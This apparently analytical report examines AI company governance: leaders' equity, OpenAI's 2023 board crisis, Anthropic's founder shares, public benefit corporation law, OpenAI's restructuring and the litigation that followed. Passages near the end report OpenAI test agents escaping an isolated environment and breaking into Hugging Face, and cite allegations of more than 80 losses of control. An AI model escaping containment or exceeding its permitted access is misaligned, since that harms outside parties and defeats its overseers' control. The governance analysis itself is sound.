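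### Other motives and missing accountability

A leader with no shares may still want power, fame or a place in history. This matters little at most companies, because running one rarely makes someone famous. At an AI company, a leader may move fast and take risks to be the person who builds artificial general intelligence, and rules about dividends don't affect that ambition. Both the leader and others can easily mistake it for devotion to the mission.

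A leader may also own shares in another company that gains from a decision. Reddit's 2024 listing documents showed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and entities connected with him owned about 9 per cent of Reddit. In May of that year, OpenAI agreed to pay Reddit for access to its content. OpenAI disclosed the connection and said that another executive had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal. Those precautions were sensible, but a list of OpenAI's own shareholders would not have revealed the conflict.

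Another objection is that directors who can override investors bear no loss when they decide badly. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), by two Harvard legal scholars, describes such directors as "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves. A company can pay managers to pursue profit because profit is measurable, but benefit to humanity is too open-ended to base a bonus on. Directors with that mission therefore have no owner who can replace them and no reward for fulfilling it.

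Most critics expect directors without a financial stake to do too little, because they will give in to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter agree that this is a risk, but add that these directors may also do too much and harm both investors and the mission.

Leaders without a financial stake are supposed to be able to make decisions without worrying about losing money. A director who would lose a fortune by delaying a product is the wrong person to decide whether to delay it. So poor accountability can't be fixed simply by giving directors shares. Directors need to answer for the quality of their reasons to someone such as a court or a public authority, as Danish foundations do.

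### What Sam Altman owns

Altman took no equity when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. His pay was small for the position, about $76,000 in 2023 according to the nonprofit's tax filing. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI.

Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI, through an investment by Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. This became an issue in the spring of 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman confirmed the interest under oath on 12 May. He also testified that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start, and had later given early employees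 equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that".

The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why Altman had not told the senators about the Y Combinator interest. The omission is hard to excuse, because the senators wanted to know what he stood to gain. But it is weak evidence that money drove his decisions if the interest is as small as he says.

Until 2024, Altman formally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that he did not tell the board he owned it.

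In September 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was considering giving Sam Altman 7 per cent of the company. It did not give him that stake in its October 2025 restructuring. At the $852 billion valuation reported in early 2026, 7 per cent would be worth about $60 billion.

In an interview that Vanity Fair published on 5 October 2026, Sam Altman said he still had no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He called his decision not to take equity a mistake and said that having none had become a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think that way. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true". He also said that the work was interesting and that he wanted to leave a mark.

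The answer is candid, and it is evidence against the premise that leaders without a stake will decide according to the mission. Altman's point about trust also has some merit, because investors and staff can predict what a large shareholder wants but have to guess at the motives of someone who has turned down billions. Still, a large shareholder's motives may conflict with the mission even if they are predictable.

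In the same interview Altman said that OpenAI would put its mission first after a stock market listing, and that if the share price fell as a result, "then it falls". A chief executive with $60 billion in stock would find that harder to say. But such a promise is easy to make before a listing, and the staff and investors who own shares may be less willing to accept a fall in the price.

### Five days in November 2023

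OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Altman had no direct equity. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were co-founders who worked for the company. The other three were independent directors without equity: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. They and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman.

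| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as its chair. Brockman resigns. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. |
| 19 November | Talks about Altman's return fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, in place of Murati. |
| 20 November | Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. OpenAI's staff threaten to follow them, and Sutskever joins the protest. |
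| 21 November | Late in the evening, OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board. |

The staff made their threat in an open letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and its chief technology officer said publicly that it would match their pay. Microsoft had already committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, so it could plausibly have rebuilt much of the company in-house.

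Many of the staff had a lot of money at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

D'Angelo was the only director to stay. The new board's other two members were the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

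### Why the board acted

In its announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The former directors gave a similar reason at the 2026 trial. Bloomberg quotes testimony that they acted on a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Sutskever testified that he had thought about his concerns for about a year. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth. Altman rejected these descriptions and told the jury he believed he was trustworthy.

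Fried and Reiter think the directors dismissed Altman at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it. But the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It also found that Altman's conduct had not made dismissal necessary. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the board that commissioned it had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back.

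Honesty and safety are hard to separate here because a board judging whether a powerful system is safe depends on what the chief executive tells it. Directors could care about safety and still give candour as their reason for removing Altman. Altman also had a personal quarrel with Toner, a board member, over an academic paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. The press reported that he had tried to get her off the board.

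None of these explanations involves the directors' own money, which somewhat supports the idea that people without a financial stake will act against a company's financial interest. The employees wrote in their letter that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission", which few directors who owned a large share of OpenAI would have said.

Sutskever is the exception because he had a financial stake. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he estimated his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, and that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. His stake was presumably worth much less in 2023, but it was still large enough to matter when he voted to dismiss Altman. Within three days he had publicly said he regretted the vote and signed the letter. The stake may not have affected his judgement,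 or it may have led him to change his position. He may also simply have feared that the company was about to collapse.

### Why the board gave way

The simplest explanation for the board's retreat is money. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* article that calls employees paid in equity "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the social mission. OpenAI's investors had no votes, but its employees could destroy the company by leaving, and those employees had a financial reason to want the chief executive back because he had made their shares valuable.

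The letter does not show whether employees signed out of loyalty to Altman or confusion about why the board had fired him. Many liked him, and the board never gave them a specific example of what he had done wrong. In the letter, they complained that the directors had provided no written evidence despite many requests. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to evidence that Fortune (2026) describes. Murati also signed the letter, although she had raised concerns about him.

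This evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations, because staff would have wanted Altman back under either one. They could still have had a financial motive despite Microsoft's promise to match their pay, since they could not be sure what a replacement for their OpenAI shares would be worth. Social pressure probably also played a part once most colleagues had signed.

On 17 November the directors could hope to replace Altman and keep the company. By 20 November, if they did not give way, Altman and most of the staff would probably do the same work inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could overrule them. Giving way had therefore become the better choice even for a director who had no financial stake and cared only about the mission.

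Fried and Reiter see the episode as a case of directors doing too much. In their account, the directors answered to nobody, made a reckless decision, and got the opposite of what they wanted. The board nearly wiped out its investors. Altman returned to run the company, all but one of the directors who had opposed him left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later quit to found possible competitors.

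They are right about the result, but the board's lack of preparation explains it better than its lack of accountability. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive without evidence they were willing to show, the support of his deputies or, apparently, a plan for Microsoft's reaction. A board of shareholders could have made the same mistakes, although it would have had more reason to think about the consequences first.

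The episode also set a board on which most of the voting majority had no equity against a chief executive who had almost none, so the dispute was not between owners and non-owners. The equity that mattered belonged to the staff, and rules about leaders' holdings do not usually cover staff. When a business depends on a few hundred people with rare skills, they can hold something close to a veto.

### Anthropic's founders

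Anthropic's co-founders are a harder case because they look like stewards on paper. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and has no economic rights. Seven co-founders hold it jointly through a company of their own. The group does not include Ben Mann, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder, according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026).

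The Class F share alone gives the founders control without profit, but each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $14 billion at the last private price, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83, the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion. Under Hansmann's definition of a nonprofit, it makes no difference that the votes and the money are in separate classes of stock, because the same people own both.

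The founders' holdings are so large that ordinary movements in the share price can change their wealth by billions of dollars. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, and each founder's stake lost about $5.7 billion on paper. If a delayed model or a critical safety report then moved the price by 10%, each founder would gain or lose about $2 billion.

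In an essay in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the offering price. But the pledge is not binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its S-1, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They also cannot sell their shares freely for up to a year after the offering, though the restriction could end sooner for some of the shares.

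If every founder keeps the promise in full, each would still own about 48 million shares, worth $4 billion at the offering price. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost each founder $400 million instead of $2 billion. The difference between $4 billion and $20 billion would hardly change how most people live, so the pledge may reduce the founders' power as donors more than their interest in the share price. They may keep much of that power too if they donate through private foundations or donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend where the money goes.

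Until the founders hand over their shares, the pledge may give them another reason to want a high share price. A founder who sincerely wants to fund medical research or help displaced workers can do more of either if Anthropic is worth more. Anthropic's charitable Public Benefit Fund also grows with the company's value. The company gave it 5 per cent of its shares, and according to Canelakes the board may add another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent increase in value above a set baseline. Charity is a better reason to want profit than personal wealth, but it could bias safety decisions in the same direction.

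Staff face the same incentives. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme under which the company matches donated shares, at three to one for the longest-serving. The programme may make them less attached to personal wealth than OpenAI's employees were in 2023, but the value of their donations would also fall if a crisis lowered the share price. Employees also have some formal power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

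Anthropic's founders keep their say over the Class F share only while they hold at least 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). That minimum is about 4.8 million shares, or $400 million at the offering price. A founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and keep the vote, but would lose it by giving away all of it. This rule moves Anthropic further from steward-ownership than the founders' wealth does. The German draft would do the opposite and exclude anyone who kept a share of the profits. Investors may find Anthropic's rule reassuring, since it keeps control with people who lose money when they do.

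## Purpose clauses and who can enforce them

A purpose clause in a company's charter commits its leaders to a goal whatever they want, whereas rules on pay and shareholdings are meant to influence what they want. The clause works only if somebody has both the right and the motive to enforce it. At most companies, only shareholders have that right, and they may gain from ignoring the clause.

### Four parts of a purpose lock

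A purpose lock has four parts:

1. Wording: how precisely does the clause tell the company what to do?
2. Amendment: who may change it?
3. Standing, the right to bring a case: who may sue if the company ignores it?
4. Remedy: what can a court order?

A precise purpose clause is of little use if shareholders can easily delete it, and a right to sue over breaches is of little use if the clause is so vague that any decision would comply with it.

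The Carl Zeiss Foundation's charter is fairly precise about when the foundation may sell its shares, and a judge can at least tell whether a sale took place. AI companies' purposes are much vaguer. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as Lévesque quotes it, commits the company "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind describes its mission in almost the same words, but on its website, where Google can change them at any time.

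Almost anything an AI company might do fits such wording. The company can justify releasing a risky model early by arguing that patients will get new drugs sooner, or that a careless rival would otherwise have released one first, and it can justify holding the model back by arguing that this prevents accidents. Vague wording can be defended, because nobody writing a charter in 2015 could have listed the dangers of 2026, and a precise rule might by now forbid the wrong thing. But the vaguer the purpose, the more its effect depends on who interprets it and who can challenge their interpretation.

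### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Delaware created the form on 1 August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, this can be a positive effect, such as an artistic, religious or technological one, on almost any group or interest other than the shareholders as such.

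The law does not specify how much weight directors should give this benefit when they balance it against shareholders' returns and other people's interests. It also protects directors who strike this balance if they were informed and disinterested and their decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Suppose a board skips a month of safety tests to launch before a competitor. If the directors first read a serious memo on the risks, a court would probably accept their decision. It would probably also accept a board's decision to delay the launch by a year, even if the delay lost billions. The balancing duty lets directors sacrifice profit but hardly ever forces them to. This helps a board that wants to act on its mission and fears a shareholder lawsuit, but it doesn't restrain a board that has no wish to act on its mission.

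Owning stock also does not, on its own, make a PBC director "interested" in a decision about the balance. An Anthropic founder on the board whose shares are worth about $20 billion could vote against delaying a model and still count as disinterested.

Only shareholders with enough stock can sue over the balance. At an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At the $852 billion valuation reported for OpenAI in early 2026, 2 per cent would be worth about $17 billion. At a listed company, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anyone who bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83 would meet it.

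So a stock market listing, which usually exposes a company to more pressure for profit, also makes its purpose easier to enforce. A charity or a wealthy activist could buy $2 million of stock to gain the right to sue. They would normally need to own the stock before the decision they objected to, and they would still face the lenient test for directors' decisions.

The people whom the company promises to benefit have no right to enforce its purpose. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe them no duty because of their interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a product can still sue under ordinary law, as they could sue any company, whatever its purpose.

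The statute specifies no remedy for a failure to balance. A court could presumably block a decision or order the board to reconsider it. Damages are less likely, because a company's charter can exempt directors from paying them unless they had a conflict of interest. A PBC must also tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not tell the public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

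### Leaving the form

Delaware once made a PBC's purpose harder to remove. A company sometimes needed a two-thirds vote, and AALS (2021), a practical guide to the form, explains when in an appendix. The original act of the Delaware General Assembly also let shareholders who objected to certain changes make the company buy their shares at a price set by a court. A 2020 amendment removed these rules. Today a board can propose dropping the public benefit from the certificate, and a simple majority of the voting power can normally approve it.

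Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is the best-known example of an exit. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada's version of the form. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own mission. xAI had not announced the change, so it went largely unnoticed for more than a year.

Delaware's old two-thirds rule would probably not have saved xAI's purpose even if it had applied, because Musk controlled the company. A supermajority requirement protects a purpose only where ownership is divided, by letting a minority of shareholders who care about the purpose block changes to it.

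PBC law is therefore weak on all four parts of the lock. Companies can make up for this in their own charters, for example by requiring an outside body's consent to any change of purpose, but the protection then comes from that body rather than from PBC law.

### A charity's purpose

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity's purpose is much harder to escape. The wording may be just as vague, but a charity has no shareholders whose returns directors could weigh against its purpose, and a public official can go to court to enforce it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there even if they are incorporated elsewhere, so OpenAI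 has to deal with both.

The remedies are also stronger. A court can block a sale, as at Hershey in 2002, and in serious cases it can remove directors or order people to return charitable assets.

Enforcement is weak because it depends almost entirely on each state's attorney general, who has many other duties and usually has to win elections. An attorney general may overlook a gradual change, settle a case because it is expensive, or put local interests first. Members of the public, the supposed beneficiaries, generally cannot sue in the attorney general's place.

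### OpenAI's first plan and its retreat

In the autumn of 2024, the press reported that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated.

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary stock. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would receive shares and spend its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept its mission but lost control of the company meant to carry it out, becoming a rich grant-maker with a large investment in AI.

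On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI said it had listened to civic leaders and talked to both attorneys general. Opponents continued to object, and one group petitioned Bonta to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Bonta on 15 May that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

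This retreat is the clearest evidence that a charity's purpose can restrain an AI company. Investors had made part of their money conditional on a restructuring, OpenAI's management had publicly argued for the first plan, and nobody with a vote inside the company blocked that plan. The attorneys general obtained the change without suing, presumably because OpenAI did not want to test in court whether a charity could give up control of its main asset. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that the nonprofit kept its power because OpenAI began as a regulated nonprofit. If OpenAI had started as a PBC, as xAI did, no attorney general would have had this kind of influence.

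Negotiations over the details took another five months. Delaware hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. California signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October. Jennings announced a day later that she would not object, and the restructuring took effect.

### What the October 2025 terms require

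The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, holds special Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group. This control doesn't depend on the Foundation's 26 per cent stake, so it won't shrink when the company issues ordinary stock. The Foundation's board can also remove directors. Neither state's terms describe this power as exclusive, so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

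OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for one existing class.

On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. This is a large departure from the usual balancing duty:

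| | Ordinary Delaware PBC | OpenAI Group since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | Shareholders | The Foundation |
| What directors weigh on safety | Returns, people affected and the public benefit | The mission alone |
| Who must agree to change the purpose | The board and a majority of votes | Also the Foundation, after 21 days' notice to California |
| Who can go to court over it | Shareholders with 2 per cent or, if listed, $2 million of stock | Also California's attorney general |
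| Reports on the purpose | To shareholders, every two years | To the public, every year |

The mission-only rule leaves room for dispute about which decisions it covers. Releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon is plainly a safety decision. Training the next model sooner, or signing a contract that will strain the company's computing capacity, may affect safety just as much, but a board could treat either decision as commercial and go back to balancing the mission against other interests.

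California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction of its own rights. The period doesn't begin until the notice contains all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to examine it. This funding should spare California the shortage of expertise that hampers German foundation supervisors.

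The memorandum requires notice but leaves the decision to give up the Class N shares, "if ever", to the Foundation's board. An attorney general who disagreed could not veto the decision, but would have three weeks to negotiate or ask a court to intervene under charity law. The list of changes that require notice also does not include changes to the Foundation's own mission, although Delaware's terms entitle Jennings to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

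The agreement can change if both sides consent in writing. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried as saying it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to ask for a change after struggling to list at a good valuation. The outcome would then depend on who held office in California and Delaware and what they wanted in return.

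Public officials also have other goals. The first commitment in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, and the introduction emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta lists the company's promise to stay in the state alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. A state official can properly want jobs for the state, but humanity has no particular interest in where OpenAI has its offices, and an official who fears losing a large employer is in a weaker position to threaten it.

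### The safety committee

The Foundation's most specific power over OpenAI's products belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and deploys models. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over such matters. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

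An outside expert interviewed in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) said the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but thought much would depend on who joined it. OpenAI had previously named four members.

The committee's power to stop a release is the best part of the arrangement on paper, because stopping a release is a definite act and the committee doesn't have to prove that the release would harm humanity. But its members are part-time directors who have to judge very complicated software, and they will rely mostly on what the company's staff tell them. The 2023 board's complaint about Altman's candour was about this kind of dependence.

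Critics doubt that the committee has enough help. The memorandum doesn't oblige the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners a year after the deal, claims that it does. It gives the Foundation a right to reasonable support from OpenAI Group free of charge, including employees and access to models. If the two disagree over how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the Foundation can't easily blame the company if the committee is short of staff.

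In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A power to stop releases could not have prevented this, since the models were experimental versions. The committee's wider authority over development might have prevented it, but only if its members had known that the test environment was unsafe and had acted in time.

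### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's board has 11 members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026. The Foundation's July appointees, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards.

This overlap weakens nearly every power in the October terms. If the Foundation votes on dismissing the company's directors, most of the voters are those directors. When the company asks the Foundation to approve a change, the same nine people make the request and grant it. They are supposed to keep the two roles separate, and the memorandum requires them to take a yearly course on the difference, which the company's compliance officer helps teach.

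One argument for overlap is that directors who know the business make better-informed owners. Another is that a separate Foundation board might learn of problems too late. But a director can be well informed without a vote on both boards, as Kolter's right to attend meetings and see documents shows. The conflict should be smaller on safety than on commercial matters, because on safety both boards must consider only the mission.

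California's terms required that within a year "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's terms required two directors who served only on that board, including Kolter. Christiano's arrival clearly meets Delaware's terms. It meets California's if "current" means a director at the end of that year, but not if it means someone who was already on the board when the parties signed. In that case, an existing director would have had to leave the company's board. The campaigners accept that OpenAI met the requirement, though only just, and Bonta doesn't appear to have objected.

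The terms also call for a majority of independent directors at OpenAI Group, but let that company's board decide who is independent. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held equity in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. Owning part of a supplier doesn't prove that a director decided badly, but an outside body would be better placed to judge than the directors' colleagues.

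Fried told Gioino that the directors are "not really constrained any more" than the board was in 2023. He does not expect them to do anything drastic soon, since Altman chose them, but he thinks one should judge a structure by how it would work over decades with less congenial people. He is thinking mainly of future directors who harm investors in the name of the mission. For now, the overlap makes the opposite failure more likely, because a board that mostly supervises itself is unlikely to overrule the company, even though it has the power to do so.

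### The word "safely"

In earlier tax filings, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing after the restructuring, it shortened this to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Critics focused on the removal of "safely". *OpenAI Report Card* treats the change as part of a longer retreat from safety, in which the company also dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years.

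Fried, however, told Gioino that the removal is "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation keeps a veto on safety questions.

He is mostly right about the law. A nonprofit is bound by the purpose clause in its certificate of incorporation, not by the description of its mission in a tax filing. Under the memorandum, the mission in the certificate stayed the same at the restructuring. OpenAI dropped the word "safely", which nobody had defined, but kept a committee that can stop a release, and the committee protects the public better than the word did.

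But Fried's argument depends on the October terms remaining in force, and he thinks OpenAI might try to loosen them. If it succeeded, anyone challenging an unsafe decision would have to rely on the general mission, and OpenAI's long-standing use of "safely" would have helped them show what that mission meant. Critics have paid less attention to the other phrase that was removed, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which described what made OpenAI different from an ordinary company but was no longer true by 2025.

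### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose as a private donor. He sued after the nonprofit had built a for-profit business with Microsoft's money, and at the 2026 trial he made two main claims. The first was breach of charitable trust, which means using assets given for a charitable purpose in a way that violates that purpose. The second was unjust enrichment, the claim that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had profited from the breach and should give up the gains. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

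He wanted the court to undo the reorganisation, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came without conditions and that the company needed the restructuring to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found for the defendants. They decided only that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) gives the limit as three years. The verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had the final say. She adopted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026).

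The Daily Journal reports that she had twice refused to end the case early on the grounds that the time limit had passed, because Musk's account of events, if true, would have put his claims within the three years. The jury evidently did not accept his account.

Both sides have claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer told reporters the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts", although the verdict form covered only the timing. Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", but the jury didn't find that either.

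The case therefore leaves undecided the main questions about charitable purpose: whether Musk's donations created a trust with enforceable terms, and whether OpenAI breached that trust by giving investors a growing share of the business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors never considered whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk had weakened his case by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival venture.

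The verdict does show how hard it can be to time a lawsuit over a company's purpose. OpenAI changed in stages between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sues at the first stage has little harm to point to, but one who waits until the harm is clear may miss the deadline. Mission drift is gradual by definition, so almost any private plaintiff would face this problem. Attorneys general have more time. California's has ten years to sue over a charitable trust. Musk's defeat also does not bind California or Delaware.

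Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has since filed the appeal or what stage it has reached. Fortune reports that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won, the court would probably order another trial rather than rule on what OpenAI's purpose requires.

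### California's suit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The October 2025 memorandum was available to him, and both parties had agreed that the same court would hear disputes about it. But the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead names, at its head, California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger the community.

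The complaint begins by alleging that OpenAI misled the public. In Bonta's account, the company promised secure test environments and constant monitoring, then tested models without either, though it knew the models were dangerous. He alleges that it missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also writes that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

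OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also said that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

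Bonta's choice of law makes sense because the October terms mostly settle who makes decisions at OpenAI and contain few rules about how it must test a model. To win under them, he would have to show that OpenAI had broken a particular promise, such as the one to consider only the mission on safety questions, and so prove what directors had in mind. To prove a nuisance, he needs to show the danger itself. He can then ask the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. He might still bring in the memorandum later, because a breach of another legal duty can count as unfair competition.

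Bonta could bring the same claims against a company with no stated purpose beyond profit. The charity's purpose gave California strong leverage when OpenAI needed the state's consent to restructure, because Bonta could refuse. Once the deal had closed, the purpose was less useful for stopping a dangerous practice than laws that apply to businesses generally.

The suit also casts doubt on how well the routine supervision has worked. Under the memorandum, senior people from OpenAI must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must provide timely information about its operations. A year later, Bonta complains that the company has answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the commitment to provide information was too loose to help him much when he needed it.

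Suing the Foundation along with the company makes sense because the Foundation's committee had authority over how OpenAI developed its models. But any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant to benefit the public. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models would avoid that problem and give the directors on both boards an obligation far more precise than their mission.

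## Trustees who can override investors

A mission guardian is any person or body, not chosen by investors, with the power to put a company's mission above investors' returns. Mission guardians can enforce a company's purpose from inside, while attorneys general and courts do so from outside and often late. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are mission guardians.

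### The argument against guardians

Founders who install guardians share three beliefs, according to Fried and Reiter: a company should partly serve society, directors chosen by investors will not make it do so, and a few people who answer to nobody can represent society instead. Fried and Reiter mainly attack the last belief. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Guardians choose their own successors, so the people whose money is at stake cannot replace them.
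2. Nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians for producing it.
3. People who face neither dismissal nor reward may act rashly as well as timidly.
4. Guardians may therefore harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time.

They call this combination "double trouble". Guardians exist to give up some profit for the mission, so harm to investors alone would not count as failure. The arrangement has clearly failed only if it harms both investors and the mission as the guardians themselves understand it.

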